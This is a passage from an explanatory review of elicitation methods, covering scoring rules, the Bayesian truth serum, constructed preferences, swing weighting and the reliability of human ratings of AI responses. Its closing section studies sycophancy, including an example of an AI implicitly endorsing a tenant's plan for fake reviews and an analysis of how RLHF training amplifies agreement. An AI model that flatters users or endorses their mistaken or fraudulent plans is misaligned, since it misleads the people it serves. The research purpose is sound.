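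Such errors can change a study's conclusion. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on why men enter competitions more often than women. Without the numbers, they found, as the original study had, that men were more overconfident, which helped explain the gap. With the numbers, men and women appeared equally confident, and confidence explained none of the gap.

The sensible course is to tell experts truthfully that accurate answers give them the best chance of the reward, and to offer the details to anyone who asks. Only one of the 60 students who weren't given the numbers asked for the details. This approach relies on experts trusting the elicitor, and those who take part for years will work out the payments for themselves. They should then see their overall chances of the reward, not just the chances for each outcome.

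### The Bayesian truth serum

A proper scoring rule needs an outcome, and many questions never get one. Nobody can look up whether an engineer has privately lost faith in a design, or has ever signed an inspection report without visiting the dam. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed a score for such questions. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer then scores

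log(actual share giving the answer / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. The score rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. Simply rewarding the most common answer would push people in a minority to hide their views.

An honest answer should be surprisingly common because people treat themselves as evidence about others. Suppose that engineers who have signed a report without a visit predict that 40% of their colleagues have too, while those who haven't predict 20%. Each engineer also knows that the two groups make different predictions. The table shows the scores each would expect if their own prediction were right.

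| The engineer | Expected score for "yes" | Expected score for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Has signed without a visit | +0.42 | −0.17 |
| Has not | −0.14 | +0.06 |

An engineer who has done it expects 40% to say yes, but knows that the others' lower predictions will pull the average prediction below 40%. She therefore expects "yes" to be more common than the group predicts. By the same reasoning, the other engineer expects "no" to be more common than the group predicts. Both do best by telling the truth, although at most one of them can be right about the shares.

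The key assumption, that people who hold a view think it more common than others do, is well supported. In a 1977 experiment by Lee Ross and colleagues, students who agreed to walk around campus wearing a sign that said "Repent" gave higher estimates of how many others would agree than students who refused. The remaining assumptions are more doubtful. People must start from the same beliefs and update them by Bayes' rule, so that everybody with the same answer makes the same prediction. The group must be large enough that no one person's answer changes the share of people giving each answer. Each person must also expect the others to be honest, because if they aren't, honesty may no longer be the best strategy.

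Weaver and Prelec tested whether the method works when these assumptions fail. They asked 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognised; 24 of the items were invented. Some people knew that the third of their group with the highest truth-serum scores would each win $25. The researchers asked the control group to answer honestly and gave $25 each to a random third of them. Half of each group also received 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise, which gave them an incentive to lie.

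The people paid according to the truth serum claimed to recognise fewer invented items than the control group, even when they also received the 10 cents. They recognised about as many real items, so they had not just become more reluctant to say yes. They also took longer (an average of 7 minutes 23 seconds, compared with 6 minutes 28 seconds), which suggests that some of the improvement came from taking more care, not only from being more honest.

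The researchers had told these people that an MIT professor invented the method and that *Science* had published it, so this description, rather than the payments, might have made their answers more honest. But in another experiment, people who received the payments without any explanation claimed to recognize fewer invented items as the survey went on. The truth serum also worked better than asking people to sign an oath, and it removed a familiar bias in what people say they would contribute to a public good.

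The evidence supports using the method in large surveys. It is weaker for a panel of ten engineers, where one changed answer shifts the share giving that answer by ten percentage points. The truth serum also can't correct sincere mistakes. If an engineer believes that the "Harlow seepage index" exists, rewarding honesty won't change their answer.

### Reciprocal scoring

Forecasts about the distant future, or about what a policy would change, pose a similar problem. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues suggest dividing forecasters with strong track records into two separate teams and asking each person to predict the other team's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. A forecaster who expects the other team to research the question well should do the same research and report the result.

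Reciprocal scoring pays forecasters for matching another team's opinion, and the same kind of incentive produces yes-men. The main differences are that the forecasters can't find out the other team's opinion and that they expect it to be good. The method fails if either of these conditions doesn't hold. Karger and colleagues give the example of Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if all three agree. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these outcomes is stable, because anyone who gives a different answer loses the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does the serious work, and that serious work leads everyone to the same number, only 500 million remains stable.

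Forecasters may also leave out information that the other team probably lacks. The proposed remedy is large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large teams don't help with shared errors, though. If every engineer learned the same error from a textbook, one who has since spotted it will still earn more by repeating it.

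Karger and colleagues first tested the method on questions whose answers would become known. Forecasters who predicted each other's forecasts were as accurate as those paid according to a proper scoring rule, and both groups were more accurate than a control group not rewarded for accuracy. This is encouraging, but the method is meant for questions where nobody can check the forecasts against a known answer.

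In a second study, superforecasters estimated how 13 American government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. The researchers asked them to suppose that the government introduced each policy immediately and that everything else stayed the same. Without that instruction, forecasters might have treated a policy as a sign that the outbreak was getting worse. Similarly, if an elicitor asks how likely a dam is to fail if the owner orders emergency repairs, and how likely if not, the first number may well be higher, because owners order repairs when a dam looks dangerous.

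The superforecasters' estimates converged, and Karger and colleagues judge in hindsight that the resulting recommendations were good. But the prize rewarded convergence, so it is not evidence that the estimates were right. An elicitor using this method could include some questions that will resolve within months, without telling the forecasters which ones, and check whether the two teams' shared answers are accurate.

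## Eliciting values when no true answer is known

The questions so far have been about facts. Now suppose that every repair to a leaking dam has drawbacks, and one would drain part of a marsh. The owner asks the residents how much it is worth paying to keep the marsh. No gauge or official report will ever show whether £1 million or £3 million was the right answer.

Most of the methods in the previous sections depend on a right answer. An elicitor can't score calibration without a true value to check against the expert's range. Test questions, performance weights and proper scoring rules fail for the same reason, so Hemming and colleagues restrict structured protocols such as IDEA to "scientific questions (not value judgments)". The Bayesian truth serum works without a known answer, but it only encourages people to report the opinion they have, and they may not have formed one.

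In *Why Preference Elicitation is not Expert Judgement*, French separates what might happen, a question for science, from how much it would matter. For the dam, this means asking engineers how many hectares of marsh each repair would drain, and asking residents what a hectare is worth to them. An elicitor who asks engineers "Which repair is best?" gets both judgements in one answer and can't separate them afterwards.

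The elicitor can still check whether the values people state change with the thing being valued, such as the size of the marsh. This check can reveal that an answer doesn't reflect a stable value, but it can't show that a stable value is wise.

### How much there is to elicit

In his 1991 article *Value Elicitation*, Baruch Fischhoff described a range of views about what values people hold before anyone asks. One extreme is that people hold articulated values on every matter, so the elicitor only has to ask clearly. The other is that people hold only a few basic values and must work out what those imply for the question at hand. An intermediate view is that people have stable values on parts of an issue but have never put the parts together.

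Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, argue that people can't know what they want in all possible situations and have to build specific preferences from more basic values. A resident with articulated values already knows what the marsh is worth to her, as she knows what she would pay for a loaf of bread. A resident with only basic values may care about herons and her water bill but has never compared them.

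How to run the interview depends on whether the elicitor thinks the resident already has a settled value for the marsh. If the resident does, a long briefing on marshes may distort it, so a short neutral question is best. If she has only basic values, she will answer a short question with a precise number that depends on whatever came to mind, so she needs help thinking it through. Both views are probably right about some questions, because people have practice at valuing things they buy often, such as bread, but few have ever bought a marsh.

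### Non-attitudes, constructed preferences and differing readings

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the matter. The political scientist Philip Converse described non-attitudes in 1964, using a survey in which the same Americans answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. People's answers in different years were only weakly correlated, and the correlation was about as strong over four years as over two. If people had been gradually changing their minds, it should have been weaker over four years.

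Converse's explanation was that a minority had fixed views and everybody else answered as if tossing a coin. If 30% of people have fixed views, evenly split between yes and no, and the other 70% toss coins, the correlation between people's answers in any two surveys is 0.3, however far apart the surveys are.

Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that vague questions can produce unstable answers from people who do have opinions. Stephen Ansolabehere and colleagues supported him in 2008 by showing that people's views looked much more stable when researchers averaged answers to many questions on the same issue. An unstable answer to one question is therefore weak evidence that a person has no opinion. Asking about things that don't exist gives clearer evidence that people will answer without having an opinion. In 1980, George Bishop and colleagues reported that about a third of people gave an opinion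 on the "Public Affairs Act of 1975", which the researchers had invented.

A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering a question, so how the question is asked helps shape it. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, describes this as one of the main themes of two decades of decision research. A resident asked to value a local marsh may value it highly if she has just read about herons, but less if she has just opened her water bill. Both answers reflect something she cares about, so neither is random.

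People may also read the same term differently. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of raters who judge whether an AI system's response is "helpful". If one rater takes the word to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, they may disagree about a response even if they value information and support equally.

The table shows how an elicitor could try to tell the three apart.

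| | Example | Same question a month later | Reworded question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A resident gives an opinion on an invented "Marsh Access Act" | The answer changes at random | The answer changes at random |
| Constructed preference | A resident values the marsh after reading about herons | The answer is similar if she reads about herons again | The answer depends on what the new wording brings to mind |
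| Differing readings | "Protecting the marsh" means keeping visitors out to one resident and letting them in to another | Each gives the same answer as before | They may agree once the question says which is meant |

Different interpretations of a term are the hardest problem to detect, because each person's own answers can be consistent. The elicitor has to ask people what they took the term to mean, or replace it with a more specific one.

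### Choosing one bet and paying more for the other

The best-known evidence for constructed preferences comes from Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, published in 1971. In three experiments, people chose between two bets and later put a price on each bet separately. One of the pairs was:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, worth $3.95 on average
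- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, worth $3.94 on average.

Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the one with the larger prize. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 students did this every time they chose the safer bet.

These answers can't all express one underlying preference. Suppose somebody prefers the safer bet but values it at $4 and the riskier one at $6. A trader could sell them the riskier bet for $6, let them swap it for the safer one they prefer, and buy that back for $4. The person would end up with no bet and $2 less than they started with.

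Slovic and Lichtenstein attribute the reversal to how people process the two questions. To set a price, people start with the amount they could win and adjust it, usually by too little, so the $16 prize pulls the price up. This is the anchoring described earlier, except that the anchor is part of the option itself. When people choose, they pay more attention to the chance of winning.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that careless or unpaid participants were to blame, and in 1979 they published an experiment designed to rule the effect out. Instead, the effect was stronger when real money was at stake. People then put a higher price on the riskier bet in about 70% of the cases in which they had chosen the safer one, compared with 56% when no money was at stake. Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu reported in 1990 that people largely stopped reversing their preferences after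 traders had exploited them a few times, but people asked to value a marsh don't get repeated practice at selling one.

A similar reversal occurs when the question is about lives. In 1988, Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic asked people about two road safety programmes in Israel. One would cost $55 million a year and leave 500 deaths, and the other would cost $12 million and leave 570. Of the people asked to choose between them, 67% picked the expensive programme. Other people saw the same figures with one missing and filled it in to make the programmes equally good. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the expensive programme.

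The expensive programme prevents 70 more deaths for an extra $43 million, or about $614,000 per death prevented. Two-thirds of people valued preventing a death at more than that by one method, but almost nobody did by the other. An official who wanted to know how much the public values preventing a death could get either answer by choosing the method.

### What people would pay to save birds

Economists use contingent valuation to put a price on things that nobody sells. They describe a benefit, such as a cleaner lake, and ask people what they would pay for it. William Desvousges and colleagues tested the method in the early 1990s by asking people what they would pay for nets to keep migratory birds out of ponds of waste oil. They told different groups that the nets would save different numbers of birds.

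| Birds saved each year | Average payment offered |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 |
| 20,000 | $78 |
| 200,000 | $88 |

A hundredfold increase in the number of birds raised the payment by 10%. At that rate, doubling the number of birds would raise it by about 1.4%. Daniel Kahneman explains this as another case of attribute substitution. People imagine one exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil and choose a payment based on how bad they feel about it, largely ignoring the number of birds.

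Researchers who use contingent valuation criticised the design of the bird study. It also told people what share of the bird population the nets would save, and the shares sound similar: "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%". Interviewers approached people in shopping centres and asked them to name an amount, which is harder than voting on a stated price. Richard Carson also listed more than thirty studies in which people offered significantly more for a larger benefit. Another reply is that people may reasonably care less about each additional bird once a programme has saved thousands.

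The design criticisms are fair, and Carson's list shows that insensitivity isn't inevitable. But a statistically significant increase can still be far too small, since a large enough survey could make even the 10% rise for the birds significant. Caring less about each extra bird could justify some flattening, but it is hard to believe that it justifies valuing the last 198,000 birds a tenth as much as the first 2,000.

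Both sides also had an interest in the result. Exxon funded the bird study while facing claims over the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, and Carson had valued the damage for the state of Alaska.

Peter Diamond proposed a stricter test that doesn't require the elicitor to decide how fast concern should diminish. One group says what it would pay to save marsh A. Another is told that marsh A is already safe and says what it would pay to save marsh B as well. A third says what it would pay to save both. The first two amounts should add up to the third, apart from small effects of having less money left.

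### Asking again and rewording

Repeating a question after a delay is the simplest check for non-attitudes. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of AI responses to their own past queries, where one response in each pair drew on stored personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same response in 68% of pairs. The rate was 73.9% when they had originally called one response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

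The second figure is close to what coin-tossing would give, although people could also answer "about the same", which counts as a change here. With 46 strong preferences and 29 slight ones, the gap between the two rates could be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if strong preferences are more settled.

More specific questions may get steadier answers. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale. When they repeated 24 judgements of each kind, they gave the same score 16 times for overall similarity, 18 times for form and 19 times for meaning. Giving the same score on a five-point scale is harder than preferring the same response twice, so these raters seem to have been more stable than those who judged which response they liked, though the samples are too small for a firm comparison.

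A stable answer can still be poor. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), people scored sections of 50 research papers twice and ranked them in much the same order each time. A language model was even more consistent, but according to the paper, this doesn't make its judgements more accurate.

Rewording the question tests for constructed preferences. In a 1981 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everybody. 72% chose the certain option when the options were described in terms of lives saved, but only 22% chose it when it was described as letting 400 people die.

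The wordings have to mean the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues accept "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" as a pair, but reject "Is this response accurate?" and "Is this response accurate and complete?" because the second adds a requirement. As with forecasts, different people should answer each version, or the same people should answer both with a delay in between.

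If the answers differ, it is better to show people both versions and ask which answer they want to stand by, and why, than to average the two.

### Swing weighting

Asking people how important something is tells the elicitor little unless it is clear how much of it is at stake. Swing weighting asks about a specific improvement instead, from the worst available outcome to the best. For the dam, it works like this:

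1. List what matters about the repairs, with the worst and best outcome on each point.
2. Imagine a repair with the worst outcome on every point. Which one would you most like to swing to its best outcome? Give that swing 100 points.
3. Give each of the other swings points in proportion to how much it matters compared with that one.
4. Divide each number of points by the total to get the weights.

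A resident might answer as follows.

| | Worst | Best | Points | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh drained | 10 hectares | None | 100 | 0.5 |
| Time without tap water | 30 days | None | 60 | 0.3 |
| Cost | £6 million | £2 million | 40 | 0.2 |

Suppose that relining the dam's core would cost £6 million and cut off the water for 15 days but leave the marsh intact. Installing a drain would cost £2 million and keep the water on, but would destroy all ten hectares. If each outcome scores from 0 at its worst to 1 at its best, in a straight line, then

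relining = 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.65

drain = 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.50

The resident's answers favour relining and imply prices that she can check. She gave 100 points to ten hectares and 40 to £4 million, so a hectare and £1 million are both worth 10 points. By the same calculation, a day without tap water is as bad as spending £200,000. If she thinks £1 million is an absurd price for a hectare of marsh, she should change the points.

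The elicitor can also work out how much the expert's answers would have to change to reverse the result. Relining wins as long as she gives the marsh more than 70 points, which means valuing a hectare at more than £700,000. If she is sure a hectare is worth more than that, she doesn't need to settle on an exact figure.

Swing weighting makes it hard to ignore the amount at stake, as people did with the birds. If the worst repair drained only one hectare instead of ten, the marsh should get about 10 points instead of 100. Someone asked only how important the marsh is would probably say "very" in both cases. An elicitor can give different ranges to different groups and check that the points change.

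The method has its own biases. Martin Weber and colleagues found in 1988 that splitting one objective into several raised its total weight, much as listing more causes of failure raises the total probability people assign to them. Replacing "marsh drained" with "herons", "frogs" and "rare plants" could therefore favour relining even if the resident's values hadn't changed. The method also assumes straight-line scores, but losing the last hectare may be worse than losing the first.

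Some people also refuse to trade a marsh for any amount of money. *In Search of Value Literacy* (Satterfield, 2001) argues that emotionally neutral questions and answers are a poor fit for some ethical views about the environment, and explores more indirect methods, including narratives. If an elicitor forces someone who thinks the marsh has no price to give a number, that number doesn't represent what the person believes. It would be more accurate to record the refusal and report it alongside the weights.

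### Guided construction

If people have to construct their preferences, an elicitor can help them do it well. John Payne, James Bettman and David Schkade proposed this in a 1999 article on what they called a building code for preferences. A building inspector checks whether the builders followed sound methods, because there is no perfect house to compare a new one with. Similarly, an elicitor who can't check a value against the truth can check whether the person arrived at it by considering everything that matters to them, understanding the options and facing the trade-offs.

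In a guided session about the marsh, residents could first list what they care about, before they see any options. Engineers would then explain what each repair would do. The residents would set swing weights, choose directly between the repairs, and look at any conflict between their weights and their choice. A resident whose weights favour relining but who chooses the drain may have left a concern off the list, such as months of building noise, and can go back and add it.

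In *Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions*, Keeney, von Winterfeldt and Eppel describe a similar approach, the public value forum, which combines focus groups with formal questions about trade-offs. They held two forums with members of the West German public to find out which values should guide long-term energy policy. In *Valuing Environmental Resources*, Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic also recommend a constructive approach to contingent valuation. They compare the survey's designer to an architect who helps build a value rather than an archaeologist who uncovers one.

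The main objection to guided construction is that the elicitor influences the values people form. An elicitor who mentions herons but not water bills will get a higher value for the marsh, and the residents will sincerely believe that value is their own. A short survey has the same problem, because its wording also influences the answers, though less visibly. The elicitor can reduce the risk of bias by having both supporters and opponents of each repair check the briefing, and by having different facilitators guide separate groups. If the groups end up with very different weights, the facilitators may be responsible.

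Guided sessions take hours, so they suit a few important decisions better than thousands of quick ratings.

### Ratings of AI responses

AI developers collect most human judgements as quick ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues used two existing datasets to test whether such ratings reflect genuine preferences. In PRISM, people talked to language models and scored the responses. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) contains 150 requests to an AI system. The same 100 people rated how harmful each request was, from 0 (such as asking about the weather in Seattle) to 100 (such as asking how to traffic children).

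The researchers used a language model to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, they set the threshold at 0.9 for PRISM and at 0.7 for PluriHarms, in which nobody rated the same request twice. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the person's two ratings differed by at least 15 points.

| | Similar pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Median rater's share of inconsistent pairs |
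|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (19.9%) | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (35.7%) | 36.7% |

Neither rate measures unstable preferences alone. The PRISM rate depends heavily on which pairs the researchers include. For example, it is 54.9% at the same threshold in an appendix that uses a much larger pool. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses. In the other 71 pairs, people may have had good reasons to score the responses differently.

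The 673 PluriHarms observations come from only seven pairs of requests. The researchers considered three of those pairs equivalent, but in the other four they thought one request was more harmful, for example because it asked for more graphic detail about cruelty to a cat. By the appendix's classification, about 106 ratings of these four pairs differed by more than 15 points in the direction the researchers thought correct. The headline rate still appears to count them as inconsistent.

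The three equivalent pairs are better evidence. In 16.7% of the 281 observations, a person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. The rate was 5% for two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives, but 24% for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person gave 100 to the reactor request that mentioned "ignoring alarms" and 0 to the one that mentioned "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms". The average ratings of the two requests differed by 15 points, so the wording shifted the group's ratings, not just those of a few erratic people. However, one researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and a reader might think that a plan to "maximize reactor power output" has a more legitimate purpose than the other request.

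The researchers also examined 44 PRISM cases in which one person gave different scores to identical responses from the same model to the same prompt. The scores differed by 35 points on average. The researchers judged what kind of answer each case was.

| Judged to be | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello": scores of 10, 50 and 100 |
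| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement error | 4 | A response that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled view | 1 | A response that agreed with a political statement: 63 and 85 |

The 44 cases don't show how common answers like the greeting example are, because the researchers selected them for differing by at least 15 points. The labels also depend on judgement. All 44 cases failed the repetition test, and the researchers separated non-attitudes from constructed preferences by asking whether anybody could plausibly have a preference about the content. They assumed that nobody could about a greeting, so all 18 cases with greetings and similar small talk counted as non-attitudes. PRISM participants also saw several responses side by side, and a plain "Hi there!" may deserve a different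 score next to a better or worse alternative.

### The harm verdicts that flipped

The most widely quotable result is that removing inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of the PluriHarms requests. The analysis behind it doesn't use repeated or reworded items. It sorts the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculates for each rater

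inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within a theme / expected variance in random groups of the rater's scores

A ratio near 1 means that a person's scores vary as much within a theme as between random requests. Raters with ratios below the median gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. The researchers then repeatedly drew five raters for each request and called the request harmful if most of them scored it above 50.

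The ratio may measure something other than inconsistency. Li and colleagues wrote the requests to range from benign to dangerous, so a careful rater's scores should vary within a theme. For example, the themes of self-harm and fraud might each contain one harmless, one borderline and one dangerous request.

| Rater | Self-harm requests | Fraud requests | Inconsistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges by theme | 90, 90, 90 | 40, 40, 40 | 0 |
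| Judges by danger | 10, 50, 90 | 10, 50, 90 | About 1 |

Measured by this ratio, a rater who ignores the difference between harmless and dangerous questions looks perfectly consistent, while one who notices it seems to answer at random. This could also explain why "consistent" raters gave higher harm scores, since someone who reacts only to the theme will give high scores even to harmless questions about self-harm. The data may contain few such extreme raters, but the ratio doesn't distinguish them from people with stable values.

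The 18.6% figure is also hard to reproduce from the appendix. Using only the raters with low ratios flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%), and using only those with high ratios flipped 11. Together these make 28, or 18.7%, so the reported figure may combine both comparisons. Verdicts also flip more easily in this dataset than in ordinary data, because its designers took 64% of the requests from the middle three of eleven levels of harm.

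The researchers also ran their own survey on wording, but it had only 15 participants and two pairs of harm requests. Overall, the evidence shows that some people give very different ratings to the same or nearly the same thing. It doesn't establish how many people do this, or how much it changes the verdicts.

### Whether random-utility models already handle this

Many statisticians would say that standard models already account for unstable ratings. In a random-utility model, a person judges each option by its underlying value to them plus a random amount that changes with every comparison. The reward-model formula in the first section works this way. If a rater picks response A over response B on 75% of occasions, the formula gives A a lead of ln 3, or about 1.1 points. The developer can infer from the variation that the preference is weak, and so has no reason to discard the inconsistent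 ratings.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences, but argue that such models don't separate weak preferences from non-attitudes or from effects of wording. Non-attitudes seem a less serious problem than wording effects. Suppose 40% of raters choose by coin toss and 80% of the others prefer A. Then 68% of all choices favour A, and its lead in log-odds shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75. The model underestimates the strength of the preference but still ranks A first.

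Wording effects can change the ranking. If a request sounds more dangerous in technical language, and every rater sees it in that language, the extra alarm will raise the model's estimate of how harmful the request is. Adding raters won't help, because they all respond to the same words. A developer could add a term for wording to the model, but could estimate it only if some raters saw a different version. The richer models that critics recommend therefore depend on the repeated and reworded questions that Ghafouri and colleagues want developers to include. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether using those checks to filter or weight ratings would produce a better reward model.

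## Supervisors of AI who reward agreement

Besides reacting to the same wording, raters may share a liking for agreement, which many researchers blame for sycophancy in AI systems. Their argument has four premises:

1. Raters prefer answers that agree with the user, even when the user is wrong.
2. The reward model learns this from their choices and gives agreeing answers higher scores.
3. Training a language model to get high scores makes it agree more often.
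4. This process is the main reason why the AI systems people use are sycophantic.

The user is the person who wrote the request, and may or may not be the rater. The fourth premise could be false even if the first three are true, for instance if language models already agree too much before anyone trains them on ratings.

### When agreement is warranted

Preferring answers that agree with users is harmless if the users are right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts agreement as sycophantic only when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance.

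One of their cases shows how hard it can be to tell. A tenant writes that the landlord ignored black mould for six months and that the tenant's daughter now has breathing problems. The tenant plans to open several accounts to destroy the landlord's ratings online. In one answer, the AI sympathises, says that posting factual reviews across platforms is just sharing what happened, and adds that the landlord made his choices. In another, it sympathises but points out that reviews from several accounts are fake, and suggests one honest review with documents and a report to the housing authorities.

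Both answers are right to express sympathy, because the grievance is plausible and nobody can check it. The first is sycophantic because it implicitly endorses the plan for fake accounts. It even uses the word "factual", so a rater in a hurry could easily miss the difference. A rater who prefers it may like its warmth or brevity without wanting to encourage fraud.

### What raters prefer

The early evidence for the first premise comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023). The researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a set of crowdworker comparisons collected by the AI company Anthropic. They had a language model describe each pair by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted a formula much like a reward model's, in which each feature adds to or subtracts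 from the log-odds that raters prefer an answer.

The formula predicted 71.3% of choices it hadn't seen, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, so between two otherwise equal answers, raters would pick the one that matched the user's beliefs at most about 56% of the time.

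"Otherwise equal" matters because raters in the same data also favored truthful answers. An answer that agrees with a mistaken user usually loses that advantage, and the formula alone doesn't show that raters would still prefer it. In a separate test, Sharma and colleagues had people choose between a correction and a well-written answer confirming the user's mistake. People tended to prefer the correction, but not reliably.

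Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked at whether the user was right. They used a language model to grade answers in HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit agreement. Chatbot Arena collects votes from visitors to a public website who compare two models' answers. Community Alignment comes from annotators in five countries and is meant for studying differences in values. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

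| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The gaps are modest, partly because the two answers in many pairs were equally agreeable. When they differed, raters chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time in each of the first two datasets and 52% in the third.

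The gaps also depended on what the user had claimed.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is often largest where agreement is appropriate, which weakens the claim that raters teach models to flatter. They also report that preferred answers were only slightly more likely than rejected ones to agree inappropriately, with gaps of 2.3, 2.0 and 0.1 points in the three datasets. But the gaps are small partly because in most pairs both answers agreed inappropriately or neither did. When only one did, raters chose it 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. Raters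 in HH-RLHF therefore favoured unwarranted agreement almost as much as agreement in general.

The figures for particular kinds of claim are less certain. They have no confidence intervals, and some may rest on little more than 100 comparisons. If half of 100 comparisons were ties, chance could easily move a gap by 14 points in either direction. The grading is also uncertain. Three grading models agreed on whether an answer was inappropriately agreeable in only 71% to 78% of cases, although all three found a positive overall gap in every dataset.

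### The rater's role and instructions

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the datasets differ partly because raters were doing different tasks. HH-RLHF asked crowdworkers to choose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. A visitor to Chatbot Arena may vote for the answer they like. An annotator in a project about values may think harder about what an answer ought to do. If so, a rating depends on the rater, the examples they see and what the developer asks them to judge, as well as on the answers.

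Suppose a dam owner claims that a dam that has leaked for years can't fail now, and an AI system either agrees or explains why it could. An owner who is asked "Which answer do you prefer?" may be tempted to choose the reassuring one, while an engineer who is asked "Which answer should a dam owner receive?" has little reason to. The two questions measure different things, even if both choices are recorded in the same column of a dataset.

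Raters also preferred agreement more strongly when users signalled that they didn't want to hear objections. In Chatbot Arena, when users made a false claim but invited criticism, voters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer (the gap was −3.5).

The explanation is plausible, but comparing three finished datasets can't establish it, because their topics and answers also differ. Language doesn't seem to be the reason, since the gap in the English part of Community Alignment was only +0.7. But among its American annotators, the gap for false factual claims was +10.1, so the preference can persist even in a project about values. A better test would show the same pairs of answers to randomly chosen groups with different roles and instructions.

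### How training amplifies a preference

A slight preference among raters can have a large effect on the trained model. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this happens. They use a standard idealisation in which training multiplies the probability of each answer by *e*^(β*r*) and then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 100%. The reward model's score is *r*, and β is how hard the developer pushes for high scores.

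Suppose the user has made a false claim, and every possible answer either agrees with it or corrects it. The model then changes as follows:

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (average of *e*^(β*r*) over agreeing answers) / (average of *e*^(β*r*) over correcting answers)

Agreement becomes more common exactly when the first average is larger than the second. If training is light (small β), the condition is that agreeing answers have a higher average score.

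In the usual reward model, the difference between two answers' scores is the log-odds that a rater prefers one to the other. For a pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer, these log-odds are ln[*P*/(1 − *P*)], where *P* is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer. Light training increases agreement if the average log-odds over all such pairs is above zero, and reduces it if the average is below zero. The average weights each answer by how often the untrained model gives it. This result assumes that the reward model fits the comparisons perfectly.

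In the dam example, suppose the untrained model agrees with the owner 30% of the time and raters prefer agreement in 60% of comparisons. If all agreeing answers share one score and all corrections share another, the two scores differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Each unit of β then multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.5.

| Strength of training (β) | Answers that agree with the owner |
|---|---|
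| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 10 | 96% |

A 60% preference becomes near-total agreement because training optimizes for the highest-scoring answers rather than reproducing the split among raters. Conversely, if raters preferred agreement in only 40% of comparisons, training at a strength of 10 would reduce agreement from 30% to less than 1%.

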